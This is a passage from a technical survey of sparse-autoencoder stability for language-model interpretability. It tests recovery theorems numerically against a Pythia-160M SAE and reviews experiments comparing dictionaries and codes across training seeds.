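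Noise that is independent of the sparse code would fit the theorems best. If it is white, it meets the assumptions of the random-noise bounds and, if its norm is small enough, those of the local-minimum theorem of Gribonval and colleagues. But in 768 dimensions, the squared norm of white noise varies by only about 5 percent from sample to sample, and that variation can't be predicted from the activation. Noise of constant strength therefore cannot explain why some tokens have predictably larger errors. Noise whose strength depends on the text could explain this, but it would not be independent of the code.

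A flat tail of weak features breaks the assumption of exact sparsity, which makes the uniform bounds weak, as the third section showed. Extra atoms don't help much if every activation contains hundreds of weak features and only k atoms can be active. Raising k does help. Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear error falls as k rises, which favours a tail. But a tail of many independent features has a nearly constant length, like white noise, so to explain the error, the tail's size would also have to depend on the text.

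Rare features may be strong when they occur and are absent otherwise. They are consistent with the observation that linear error shrinks as the dictionary grows. They don't violate sparsity, but the SAE then has fewer atoms than the true dictionary, and Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem gives no guarantee in that case.

The low-rank dense part has the clearest experimental evidence, from the retraining experiment and the linear path. It also violates the conditions on supports. Garfinkle and Hillar require each atom to be the only one shared by some group of supports, which is impossible for the other atoms if one atom is active in every sample. Nelson and colleagues need this only for some random pairs of supports, but such pairs can become very rare. With 100 dense atoms, each independently active on 30 percent of tokens, only about one pair of supports in 12,000 shares none of them. At 10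 percent activity, 37 percent of pairs share none.

Removing the dense part first would avoid this problem and change the other atoms only slightly. Removing 24 of the 2,304 dimensions in Gemma-2-2B takes away about 1 percent of a randomly oriented atom's squared length.

However, the dense part need not account for much of the reconstruction error. Delisle and Tan found that less than 0.3 percent of the error lies along the first principal component, because SAEs reproduce it well. When they removed this component before training and added it back afterwards, the error in the other directions fell by 34 percent for Qwen-2.5-7B, but only by 0.8 to 4.9 percent for the other models they tested. The first component therefore harms reconstruction mainly by taking up atoms. Other dense directions could still contribute to the linear error that Engels and colleagues expect to remain in very large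 SAEs.

Curved structure in the activations is the hardest to reconcile with the theorems, because there may be no true dictionary A with k-sparse codes. If the activations lie on a circle and only one atom may be active at a time, eight evenly spaced atoms leave 5 percent of the squared length unexplained, and 80 leave 0.05 percent. If two atoms may be active, four atoms are enough to reproduce every point exactly. On a d-dimensional surface with one active atom per point, the squared error falls only as m^(−2/d), where m is the number of atoms. At d = 20, ten times as many atoms reduce the error by 21 percent, which would be hard to distinguish from an error that has stopped falling.

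Zaher and colleagues trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces. A surface's number of dimensions determined how fast the reconstruction error fell as the dictionary grew, and its curvature determined how much error remained at the largest dictionary size. In Gemma 2, similar geometric measurements predicted how fast the error falls at layers left out of the fit, while layer depth alone did not predict this reliably. The fits also estimated how much error would remain at each of six layers however large the dictionary. These estimates followed the expected order, but six layers are too few to be strong evidence.

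*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that dividing activations into 256 clusters and using 16 principal components in each captured 84.0 percent of the variance, while a single set of 256 components captured 74.5 percent. This shows that activations are simpler locally than globally, but it doesn't establish curvature, because the clusters could use up to 4,096 directions in total, compared with 256 for the single set, and activations built from different small sets of flat features would also form low-dimensional groups.

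Curved structure could also explain why SAEs miss some features. Michaud and colleagues found that an SAE may lower its loss more by using extra atoms to represent a common curved feature than by learning rare features. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million atoms learned only 3 million features. But when they let points on an artificial surface vary in distance from the origin as well as in direction, extra atoms soon stopped lowering the loss. They did not determine which case describes real language models.

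The nonlinear error could also come from the encoder. Engels and colleagues tested this by keeping the dictionary and replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit, a greedy search for a better code with the same number of active atoms. Total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 percent, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. This suggests that much of the nonlinear error comes from the dictionary or the activations themselves, though a greedy search can miss the best code.

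## Do the stability bounds say anything about language-model sparse autoencoders?

Nelson and colleagues published enough detail about one family of SAEs to put numbers into the bounds. They trained the SAEs on layer 12 activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model, using 512 million tokens. The activations have n = 768 dimensions, and each SAE has m = 4,096 atoms, of which k = 40 can be active at a time. Nelson and colleagues did not put these numbers into the classical bounds or their own theorem, so the calculations that follow are ours.

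Every activation was scaled to length 1, and the standard SAE, which keeps the 40 largest coefficients, has a mean squared error of 0.166. This must be the squared length of the whole error vector, because if it were an average over the 768 coordinates, the total would be 127, while an SAE that always returned zero would have a total of only 1. The squared error is therefore 16.6 percent of the squared length of the activations on average, and the root-mean-square error is 0.41. The fraction of variance unexplained is at least 16.6 percent, because subtracting the average activation can only reduce the total squared length.

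The reconstruction has a length of about 0.91, and so does the code if its active atoms are close to perpendicular. Each active atom then contributes 2.1 percent of the squared length on average, so the missing part equals the contribution of about eight more atoms.

### Bounds for a known dictionary

Suppose the SAE's dictionary is the true one and the part it fails to reconstruct is noise with η ≈ 0.41. If two codes both fit the input to within η, their reconstructions can be up to 2η ≈ 0.81 apart. Even with perpendicular atoms, the codes could then differ by 0.81, or 89 percent of the code's length. A stability constant much larger than the one for perpendicular atoms would make the bound vacuous.

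The coherence bounds don't reach k = 40 at all. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions,

M ≥ √((4,096 − 768)/(768 × 4,095)) = 0.0325.

Even for the best possible dictionary, the bound for the sparsest code requires k < (1 + 1/M)/2 = 15.9, so it applies only up to k = 15. The bound of Donoho and colleagues for l1 minimisation applies only up to k = 7. Covering k = 40 with this many atoms would require at least 2,474 dimensions for the sparsest code and 3,526 for l1 minimisation.

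The learned dictionary is worse than the best conceivable one. For each input, Nelson and colleagues took the 80 atoms with the strongest encoder response and measured how close they are to perpendicular. The eigenvalues of such a group's inner-product matrix average 1, and they would all equal 1 if the atoms were perpendicular. Their mean squared deviation from 1 was 0.183, compared with 0.103 for random atoms. The typical inner product within a group is therefore about 0.048. M is at least that large, so the two coherence bounds cover at most k = 10 and k = 5. If the dictionary contains a nearly opposite pair of atoms, as SAE dictionaries often do, the first bound covers only k = 1.

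The same measurement implies that some eigenvalue must differ from 1 by at least √0.183 = 0.43, so the restricted isometry constant δ₂ₖ is at least 0.43. The error bound for the sparsest code, 2η/√(1 − δ₂ₖ), is then at least 1.08, and Cai and Zhang's bound for l1 minimisation is at least 3.5. Both exceed the length of the code. The true δ₂ₖ may be much larger, but finding it would mean checking about 10¹⁷⁰ groups of atoms.

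Treating the missing part as a tail gives a still weaker bound. If it consisted of equal coefficients on the other 4,056 atoms, with an ℓ₂ norm of 0.41, t₁/√k would be 4.1. The constant in the uniform bound is at least 3.7 for a dictionary of this shape, so the error bound would be at least 15.

### Bounds for a learned dictionary

Garfinkle and Hillar's sample count depends on the number of possible supports, C(4096, 40), which is about 10^96.5. With the supports arranged in a circle, the theorem requires

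N = m(k − 1)·C(m, k) + m ≈ 4,096 × 39 × 10^96.5 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁰¹

samples. The SAE trained on about 5 × 10⁸. A single support would already need about 10⁹⁸ codes.

The theorem also tolerates only an extremely small error. With so many codes on one support, the codes crowd together, and by the lower bound derived earlier, C₁ is at least about 10¹⁰⁰ for signals of length at most 1. A better proof could reduce C₁ enormously, but not by enough. The theorem requires C₁ε to be below √((1 − M)/2), which is at most 0.70 here, but ε is 2η = 0.81 and C₁ cannot be less than 1. Even if C₁ were 1, the squared error would have to fall from 0.166 to about 0.12 to meet this requirement.

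The local-minimum theorem of Gribonval and colleagues also does not apply, because several of its conditions are not met. It requires k ≤ m/(16(‖A‖ + 1)²). Since ‖A‖ is at least √(m/n) = 2.3, k can be at most 23, but the code has 40 active atoms. The length of the noise, η, must also be less than a quarter of the smallest active coefficient. In a code of length 0.91 with 40 active atoms, that coefficient is at most 0.14, so η must be below 0.036.

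| Result | Most favourable requirement | Pythia SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence, sparsest code | k ≤ 15 | k = 40 |
| Coherence, l1 minimisation | k ≤ 7 | k = 40 |
| Gribonval and colleagues | k ≤ 23, noise below 0.036 | k = 40, error 0.41 |
| Gribonval and colleagues, samples | order of 5 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10⁸ |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, samples | 5 × 10¹⁰¹ | 5 × 10⁸ |

### A theorem made for sparse autoencoders

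The theorem of Nelson and colleagues fits SAEs better because it compares two learned dictionaries, B and B′, without assuming a true one. Its bounds depend on three constants. The restricted isometry constant δ < 1 applies to the union of any two supports that occur in the data, and ε is the largest reconstruction error on any activation. The third constant, ζ, measures how diverse the codes are. On each support, k codes that also share a support in the other SAE must form a k × k matrix whose smallest singular value is at least ζ. Each atom must also be the only one shared by some pair of supports.

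Let α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²) and define

q = (1 + 2/α)·2√k·ε / (ζ√(1 − δ)).

If q ≤ ¼√(1 − δ), the atoms of B and B′ can be matched one to one, up to sign, so that each pair is at most 2q apart. With the same matching, the two codes of any activation differ by at most

2ε/√(1 − δ) + 2√k·q·(L + ε)/(1 − δ),

where L is the length of the longest activation. Both limits are proportional to ε when ε is small.

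The proof starts like Garfinkle and Hillar's. If k diverse codes share a support S in the first SAE and a support T in the second, the sine of the largest angle between the subspaces corresponding to S and T is at most 2√k·ε/(ζ√(1 − δ)).

If two supports S₁ and S₂ share only atom i, restricted isometry keeps their subspaces well apart in every direction except that of atom i. A vector in the first subspace at distance d from the line through atom i is at least αd from the second subspace. The matching supports T₁ and T₂ must therefore share exactly one atom, which is the partner of atom i. If they shared none, their subspaces would be too far apart for atom i to be close to both, which it is. If they shared two or more, some combination of two shared atoms would be perpendicular to atom i and still close to the subspaces of both S₁ and S₂, which the bound rules out.

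Once the atoms are matched, the difference between the two codes lies on the union of two supports that occur in the second SAE. Restricted isometry then implies that the codes are close if the reconstructions are close.

Restricting δ to pairs of supports that occur helps, because one can sample such pairs instead of searching 10¹⁷⁰ groups. But a sample estimates typical values, and the theorem depends on the worst pair. The condition on shared atoms also looks achievable, because two random supports of 40 atoms share 0.39 atoms on average and 512 million tokens form about 10¹⁷ pairs.

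### Putting the SAE into the theorem

The most favourable constants are δ = 0 and ζ = 1. Then α = 1, and the condition on q becomes

ε ≤ 1/(24√40) = 0.0066.

The observed root-mean-square error is 0.41, about 60 times too large, and the largest error on any activation must be at least 0.41. The SAE's squared error would have to fall from 16.6 percent of the activation to 0.004 percent. Under the rare-feature model in the previous section, quadrupling the number of atoms halves the squared error, so this reduction would take about 60 billion atoms, assuming the error has no floor.

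Even an error of 0.0066 would give only weak guarantees. Matched atoms could be 0.5 apart (a cosine of 0.875), and the limit on the difference between codes would be 3.2, over three times the length of an activation. That limit falls below 1 only when ε is below about 0.002.

The actual constants are less favourable. If the measured eigenvalues are typical of the pairs of supports that occur, δ is at least 0.43, which lowers the permitted error to 0.0032 even with ζ = 1. Nelson and colleagues trained a variant with better-conditioned atoms, which had a squared error of 0.148, the lowest of the four they compared. Its error is still about 100 times too large.

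The ideal ζ = 1 is also unrealistic. With activations of length 1 and perpendicular atoms, it requires 40 perpendicular codes on the same support. The standard SAE's active coefficients are positive, so each of those codes would have to put almost all its weight on a different atom. If the coefficients instead vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the smallest singular value of 40 such codes is typically around 0.1/√40 = 0.016, and the permitted error is about 0.0001. Choosing the most varied codes from a large set would raise both somewhat.

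The ζ guaranteed by the theorem is much smaller still, partly because of the repair made after the Lean formalisation. The repair assumes that the codes on each support fill a region of positive volume. At least one support of the second SAE must then cover a share 1/C(m, k) of that region, and the proof picks k diverse codes from this share, so the number 10^96.5 enters the calculation again. With δ = 0 and activations of length 1, the published formula gives a ζ below 10^−4,400.

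Most of that is slack in the proof. If the second SAE used one support for the whole region, the formula would still give at most about 10^−541, even when the codes fill a ball that contains 40 perpendicular codes of length 1. Nelson and colleagues formalised the later part of the argument, which takes ζ as given, but not the volume estimate that produces ζ. Formalising it in Lean also showed that two of their original assumptions were unnecessary. One was that the encoder's coefficients are the best possible for the atoms it selects. Dropping this assumption is useful because real encoders rarely satisfy it.

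The diversity condition might fail in real activations. On any one support, the encoder's output is an affine function of the activation (a linear function plus a constant), so 40 coefficients can vary independently only if the activations with that support vary in at least 40 directions. Nelson and colleagues consider it pathological for them to vary in fewer. But the previous section described clusters of activations in which 16 principal components captured 84 percent of the variance. A little variation in the other directions would formally satisfy the condition but still leave ζ tiny. This is hard to settle from the data, because 512 million tokens can supply 40 codes each for at most 13 million supports.

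### Dictionaries designed for a guarantee

One response is to design the dictionary so that a recovery theorem can apply to it. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) restricts each atom to d of the n coordinates, chosen at random before training. Atoms that share few coordinates are easier to tell apart. The theorem requires every group of s ≤ 2k atoms to use at least (1 − γ)ds different coordinates, where γ measures the overlap. It also requires the nonzero entries of each atom to have similar magnitudes. The number β, defined as √d times the largest entry in the dictionary, is 1 when all nonzero entries are equally large.

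If 2β²γ < 1, then every 2k-sparse vector u satisfies

‖Au‖₁ ≥ √d·(1/β − 2βγ)·‖u‖₁.

Every k-sparse code is then unique without noise. A second theorem guarantees that orthogonal matching pursuit finds the support if β²γ(2k + 1) < 1, where γ now covers groups of up to k + 1 atoms.

The main experiments used 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions with k = 64, on activations from Pythia-70M. With d = 7 nonzero entries per atom, a typical group of 128 atoms has 896 nonzero entries spread over about 424 coordinates. That makes γ about 0.53, so 2β²γ exceeds 1 even in a typical group. With d = 50, the group has 6,400 nonzero entries for 512 coordinates, so γ is at least 0.92 however they are arranged. For matching pursuit, γ would have to be below 0.008, but at d = 7 the median γ among the 64 atoms active on an input was 0.36.

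Mendoza-Smith also searched for the worst groups and found that every trained SAE tested violated both conditions by a wide margin. The paper therefore presents the theorems as motivation for the design and doesn't claim that they cover the experiments. The theorems apply to large random masks if k is a small enough fraction of n and the entries stay even enough.

Noise would be a problem even if the conditions held. In the ideal case of β = 1 and γ = 0, the inequality implies that two k-sparse codes that both fit an activation to within η differ by at most 2η√(n/d) in the l1 norm, which is 17η for d = 7. The SAE's error was 54 percent of the activation's length, so the limit is 9.2 for an activation of length 1. This is larger than the l1 norm of any 64-sparse code of length 1, which is at most 8. An ordinary SAE of the same size had an error of 34 percent, so restricting the atoms also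 makes the noise assumption harder to meet.

### An incoherence check on a reasoning model

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, report that their SAE satisfies the conditions of a recovery theorem. They trained the SAE, which has 2,048 atoms, on activations from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, taken at the end of each reasoning step. Their theorem states that any local optimum of SAE training recovers the true atoms, up to order and scale, if the true dictionary has coherence at most μ < 1, the codes have k < c/μ active atoms for some universal constant c, and the noise is bounded. In an appendix, they report that the learned atoms' largest cosine similarity and the number of active atoms are within the range the theorem allows.

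This check shows only that μ is below 1, which rules out parallel or opposite atoms but doesn't establish the theorem's condition, k < c/μ. That condition can't be tested as stated because the theorem gives no value for c. The proof requires (2k − 1)μ < 1, which corresponds to c of about ½. With ten active atoms, the coherence μ must be below 0.053.

The check also uses the learned dictionary, while the assumption is about the true one. Zhang and colleagues justify this substitution by the low reconstruction error, but a dictionary with rotated pairs of atoms can reproduce every signal perfectly and still be wrong. The substitution would be safe if the theorem's conclusion were already known to hold.

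The proof bounds the interference from other active atoms using the smallest active coefficient, α, to show that thresholding finds the support. But atoms with larger coefficients interfere more, so this step works only if all active coefficients are equally large. The proof then compares the loss of wrong dictionaries with that of the true one, which could at best show that the true dictionary is a global optimum. This doesn't rule out other local optima, and Tang and colleagues' example with two features shows that SAE training can stall at a worse solution.

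None of this undermines the paper's steering experiments. The number of reflection steps on a set of mathematics problems ranged from 58.6 to 166.9 as the strength of an intervention along SAE directions varied. These directions therefore affect the model's reasoning, but other directions might too.

### If the missing part were random noise

Average-case theory gives much better results for the Pythia SAE. Shi and colleagues note that recovery can succeed even where a coherence proof doesn't guarantee it.

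If the missing 16.6 percent were white noise, its standard deviation in each dimension would be 0.41/√768, or 0.0147, and only about 40/768 of its squared length would fall in the span of the active atoms. If the support were also known and the atoms were nearly perpendicular, the error in the code would be about 0.093, or 10 percent of the code's length.

Finding the support also looks possible. If a code of length 0.91 had forty equal coefficients, each would be 0.14, or 9.8 standard deviations. The lasso needs coefficients of 4.1 standard deviations times a constant above 1. It also needs about 665 dimensions if the dictionary is Gaussian, and the activations have 768. At this noise level, the activation could carry up to about 690 nats of information, and identifying the support takes 222.

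The training set is large enough by the same standard. The signal-to-noise ratio is about 5, so least squares with known codes would estimate each atom to within about 0.0013 from 512 million samples. Learning the codes and atoms together is harder, but no known lower limit rules it out with this much data.

These estimates assume random atoms, drawn independently of the codes, and an error that doesn't depend on the activation. Neither assumption fits well. The groups of atoms that Nelson and colleagues measured are more correlated than random ones, and in other models, Engels and colleagues could predict about half of the SAE error vector from the activation. The average-case numbers therefore describe what would be possible if the residue behaved like noise, but they don't guarantee it for this SAE.

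### A failed condition is not a finding of instability

All the positive theorems give sufficient conditions. When a condition fails, the theorem no longer bounds the error, but the error may still be small.

For example, Nelson and colleagues ran a synthetic experiment at exactly this size. They generated noiseless signals from 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions with k = 40, and trained on about 82 million samples. The coherence bounds fail as before, and the sample is still some 10⁹⁴ times smaller than Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem requires. One of their SAE variants had a squared error of 0.001. This corresponds to an error length of about 0.03, roughly five times what their own theorem permits with ideal constants. Yet the dictionaries this variant learned in different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.999.

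Their theorem about dictionaries that leave the choice of active atoms ambiguous does not show that trained SAEs are unstable either. The formal proof uses an example dictionary whose atoms all lie in a single k-dimensional subspace, which would not normally be true of a trained dictionary for 768-dimensional activations.

Still, with an error of 0.41, two SAEs' codes can differ substantially, and no better proof can rule this out. Suppose an activation consists of 48 perpendicular atoms with equal coefficients, and two SAEs have learned all of them perfectly. Each SAE may use only 40 atoms, so each misses one sixth of the squared length, almost exactly the observed 16.6 percent. If the two sets of eight omitted atoms don't overlap, the SAEs share only 32 active atoms, and their codes are 0.58 apart. This distance is 63 percent of each code's length, even though the dictionaries are identical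 and the reconstruction errors are equal. The worst-case limit for perpendicular atoms, 2η, was 0.81.

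## How stable are sparse autoencoders in practice, and what limits them?

Researchers test stability by training the same SAE several times on the same activations, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They then compare the learned dictionaries and, less often, the codes.

### Atoms that two runs share

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 atoms each on the output of one feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest encoder outputs and sets the rest to zero. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

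Atoms have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total cosine similarity. They did this once for the decoder's atoms and once for the encoder's directions. An atom counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. Only 42 percent of atoms were shared, and the share was 30 percent for SAEs with about 131,000 atoms on Llama 3 8B.

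Adding more training runs only slowly reduces the share of atoms found in just one SAE. With nine seeds, about 35 percent of the atoms in a given SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. These unshared atoms were harder to interpret on average, but some had a clear meaning, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. A single training run therefore misses some interpretable atoms that another run would find.

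Agreement fell as the dictionary grew and as more atoms could be active, and it rose with longer training. On GPT-2, agreement was higher among SAEs trained with an l1 penalty than among TopK SAEs.

### Why another study found more agreement

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report a much higher figure for Pythia-160M. They matched only the decoder atoms and found a mean absolute cosine of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs. They also found the opposite ranking of architectures, with TopK ahead of the l1 penalty.

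An average cosine of 0.80 cannot be compared directly with a shared fraction of 42 percent. The average could be 0.80 even if only a third of the atoms had a cosine above 0.7, provided that third matched perfectly and the rest were just below 0.7. Song and colleagues also published the number of pairs in several similarity ranges. These counts show that at least 48 percent of their atoms exceed 0.7. The actual share is probably well above that, but they did not also require the encoder directions to agree.

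Other differences favoured agreement. Their dictionaries had half as many atoms, and for each architecture they chose the settings that gave the highest agreement. They also used activations from a different part of the model. However, they trained on only 500 million tokens, which should have lowered agreement. Nobody has varied all these factors one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes.

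The ranking of architectures may depend on rare atoms. In the TopK SAEs, the 127 rarest atoms, active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average cosine of 0.51, while the 33 most common had 0.96. The l1 SAEs had more rare atoms, which lowered their average. Paulo and Belrose compared architectures on a different model, so the two rankings don't strictly contradict each other.

An average cosine also needs a baseline. In a synthetic test with 16 atoms in 8 dimensions, the TopK SAE matched the true dictionary with an average cosine of 0.97, and the l1 SAE with 0.63. By a rough calculation, two unrelated random dictionaries of that size would match at about 0.6, so the l1 SAE barely did better than chance. For 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions, the baseline is only about 0.14, so the result on Pythia is far above chance.

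Song and colleagues explain the stability of TopK SAEs with Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem. They argue that training pushes the encoder to recover every k-sparse code from its signal, which would imply the spark condition. But by the rank argument in the eighth section, a one-pass encoder can't recover every code exactly if there are more atoms than dimensions. The theorem also requires exact reconstruction and an enormous number of samples. It may suggest why sparsity helps, but it doesn't explain a cosine of 0.80.

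### More data

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For a TopK variant on Gemma-2-2B, the share of atoms with a strict match in the reference rose from 2 percent at 5 million tokens to 29 percent at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with the smaller training sets, so an SAE can reproduce activations accurately long before its atoms stabilize.

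They also prove that the atoms of the two SAEs converge as the data grow, but the proof assumes that all optimal SAEs have the same atoms and that training finds an optimum, and both assumptions are in doubt.

Ghosh and colleagues describe a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that may explain part of the disagreement. Atoms that vary between seeds contribute little to reconstruction and lie in low-dimensional subspaces that recur from run to run. Different runs may therefore recover the same subspace but with different axes, like the rotated pairs of atoms in the fifth section.

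### Similar dictionaries, different codes

Nelson and colleagues measured the codes as well as the dictionaries. After matching the atoms, they computed the overlap between the two supports for each activation as the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one.

The comparison covers four variants. The first is the Pythia-160M SAE from the previous section. The second keeps the 40 coefficients with the largest absolute values and allows negative ones, so a single atom can replace a pair of opposite atoms. The third adds a penalty that brings atoms closer to perpendicular if they are likely to be active together. The fourth also replaces the one-pass encoder with one that refines the code in five steps.

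| Variant | Squared error | Mean cosine of matched atoms | Support overlap | Code difference, relative to code length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Signed codes | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Signed, with penalty | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Signed, with penalty and five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

An overlap of 0.40 means two TopK runs share about 23 of their 40 active atoms. Signed codes raise this to about 31. The variant with the lowest reconstruction error has the lowest overlap, so better reconstruction doesn't necessarily make supports more stable.

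Much of the remaining disagreement concerns weak coefficients. With signed codes, about 9 of the 40 active atoms differ between runs, but the code difference is 0.21, so these atoms account for only about 2 percent of the code's squared length. For TopK, about 17 atoms differ, and they account for up to about 12 percent. Such disagreement is typical of codes without a gap, described in the fourth section. It also explains how the five-step variant can have a lower support overlap than TopK but a smaller code difference.

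The benefit of signed codes may not carry over to other models. On DINOv2, a vision model, they raised the overlap only from 0.519 to 0.524, and adding the penalty raised it to 0.585. On Pythia, signed codes lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.33 on a test of removing spurious correlations by switching off atoms.

### One dictionary, two encoders

Nelson and colleagues' impossibility theorem shows why a stable dictionary alone can't guarantee stable codes. Their example contains k perpendicular atoms a₁ to aₖ and two more atoms in the plane of the last two:

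b₁ = (aₖ₋₁ + κaₖ)/√(1 + κ²), b₂ = (κaₖ₋₁ + aₖ)/√(1 + κ²),

where κ is between 0 and 1. Any other atoms lie in the span of a₁ to aₖ, so every reconstruction does too.

The atoms a₁ to aₖ can express any such reconstruction. So can a₁ to aₖ₋₂ together with b₁ and b₂, because b₁ and b₂ span the same plane as aₖ₋₁ and aₖ. With κ = 0.5, for instance, aₖ₋₁ equals 1.49b₁ − 0.75b₂. We can therefore turn any encoder for this dictionary into two new ones by rewriting its reconstruction with each set of atoms. Both have the same error as the original, and both are continuous if the original is. Whenever the reconstruction has a component in the shared plane, the two new encoders have different supports, so at least one has a different support from the original.

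This dictionary fails the spark condition, and the rewritten encoder starts from another encoder's reconstruction, so it isn't an ordinary one-pass encoder. Evidence about trained SAEs therefore has to come from experiments.

### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

In the synthetic experiment from the previous section, the five-step variant reached a support overlap of 0.997. This setting was much easier than real activations because the signals had no noise and the active coefficients were far from zero. Nelson and colleagues made each code by drawing 4,096 Gaussian coefficients and keeping the 40 largest in absolute value, so most active coefficients had magnitudes between 2.6 and 3.7. When the true atoms came in clusters, the overlap fell to 0.87.

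TopK reached only 0.11 on the unclustered data, but the comparison was unfair. The true codes had negative coefficients, so a TopK SAE would have needed two atoms for each true one, but it had only as many atoms as the true dictionary.

Signed codes with a one-pass encoder gave an overlap of 0.49, even though the dictionaries from different runs matched at a cosine of 0.94. When Nelson and colleagues kept those dictionaries but computed the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, the overlap rose to 0.91, so the encoder was clearly the main obstacle in this case. On Pythia, however, the same change lowered the overlap from 0.63 to 0.40. A more careful search for each code doesn't help there, although matching pursuit is greedy and may miss the best code.

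*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, by O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, gives more evidence that the encoder is a problem. They proved that a one-pass encoder can't recover every sparse code exactly, and tested encoders on 16 atoms in 8 dimensions with three active. With the true dictionary fixed, the codes from a network with a hidden layer correlated almost 10 percent better with the true codes than the standard encoder's did, and optimising each code separately did best.

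O'Neill and colleagues also trained SAEs on GPT-2 activations. The larger encoder lowered the normalised squared error from 0.061 to 0.055 and used fewer active atoms, 31 instead of 36, but it left 22 percent of the dictionary unused, compared with 11 percent for the smaller encoder. Its atoms scored higher on an automated test of interpretability. They did not report whether different seeds gave the same atoms. Their proof does not rule out a one-pass encoder that works well on typical codes, and an encoder with several steps can avoid the limit.

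Barin-Pacela and colleagues instead concluded that the dictionary was the main obstacle in their synthetic tests (section 8). Solving the lasso with an SAE's dictionary hardly improved the codes, even when the solver started from the SAE's own code. Many of the SAE's atoms pointed in substantially wrong directions, which a better solver can't correct.

They also tested classical dictionary learning, which alternates between solving the lasso for every signal and updating the atoms. With 100 concepts in 47 dimensions and ten active, the correlation between its codes and the true ones rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once there were 1,000 training samples. More data didn't bring SAEs up to this level. But the classical method failed too as the problem grew. With 5,000 concepts, its atoms had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

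These results are consistent if the encoder matters mainly once the dictionary is good. O'Neill and colleagues found that the encoder clearly mattered when they supplied the true dictionary, and Nelson and colleagues found the same when the learned dictionaries agreed closely. Barin-Pacela and colleagues had worse dictionaries, and changing the encoder made little difference. The encoder also affects the dictionary during training, because the atoms adapt to the codes it produces. In Nelson and colleagues' synthetic test, the five-step encoder raised the agreement between dictionaries from 0.933 to 0.999.

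Language models have no true dictionary to compare with, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could predict text categories from the codes, using Gemma-2-2B and 16,384 atoms. Accuracy averaged 95.8 percent with classical dictionary learning, 94.6 percent with a TopK SAE and 95.6 percent with the raw activations. This shows that the classical method is practical at that size, but not that its atoms are closer to the model's own.

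*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* derives upper and lower bounds on the error in the codes that hold even when the reconstruction is exact and the dictionary is correct. The upper bound depends on coherence and sparsity, and the lower bound comes from instability between the encoder and the decoder. A penalty that encourages self-consistent codes improved recovery on synthetic and real data without changing the architecture.

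### When the wrong dictionary has the lower error

Training can also move away from the true dictionary because a wrong one fits better. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows this with five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each feature is active on 40 percent of inputs, so an input has two active features on average. One of the five tends to occur with each of the others.

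An SAE that could use two atoms per input on average learned all five features. When the limit was lowered to 1.8, four of the atoms moved away from their features and took on a component of the fifth feature. A bad starting point can't explain this error, because training started from the true dictionary. If an atom tilts towards a feature that often occurs with its own, it reproduces part of that feature even when the limit doesn't allow a second atom. When the correlation was negative, the atoms tilted the other way.

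In a larger test with 50 features, an average of 11 were active at a time, but the SAE could use only five. Under that limit, the true dictionary had a squared error of 4.88 and the trained one had 2.73, so ranking SAEs by reconstruction error at a fixed sparsity would place the true dictionary below the trained one. A limit of 18 also produced atoms that mixed features, though many of the other atoms were still correct.

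To find a suitable limit on active atoms per token in real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how strongly typical activations project onto atoms that should be inactive. These projections should be small if each atom represents one feature. For SAEs with 32,768 atoms on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the measure suggested a limit of about 200. Detecting concepts from a few atoms also worked best near that limit. Many public SAEs use fewer than 100 active atoms per token.

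The estimate is indirect, and a single limit may not suit every atom. At 750 active atoms on Gemma, some atoms seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed. But if 200 is roughly right, choosing k for the highest agreement between seeds could favour mixed atoms, because Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as k rises. In Song and colleagues' synthetic tests, however, agreement peaked near the true k.

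The unexplained part of the activation can also change the support directly. In the Pythia SAE of the previous section, it accounted for 16.6 percent of the activation's squared length, while an average active atom accounted for 2.1 percent. If an eighth of the unexplained squared length lay along one inactive atom, that atom would respond as strongly as an average active one. Random noise would almost never concentrate this much along one atom, but a dense or curved component could.

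### Correlated atoms and unused atoms

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) attributes two common failures, coefficients that are too small and atoms that stop activating, to correlated atoms combined with an l1 penalty. On Pythia-70M, the l1 penalty shrank coefficients by up to about 25 percent when 22 atoms were active.

In their analysis, the code becomes more sensitive to the signal as the active atoms approach linear dependence and correlate more with inactive atoms. They call the lasso code discontinuous, but for a fixed dictionary with unique codes, it changes continuously with the signal. It can still change very fast, which is hard for a one-pass encoder to reproduce.

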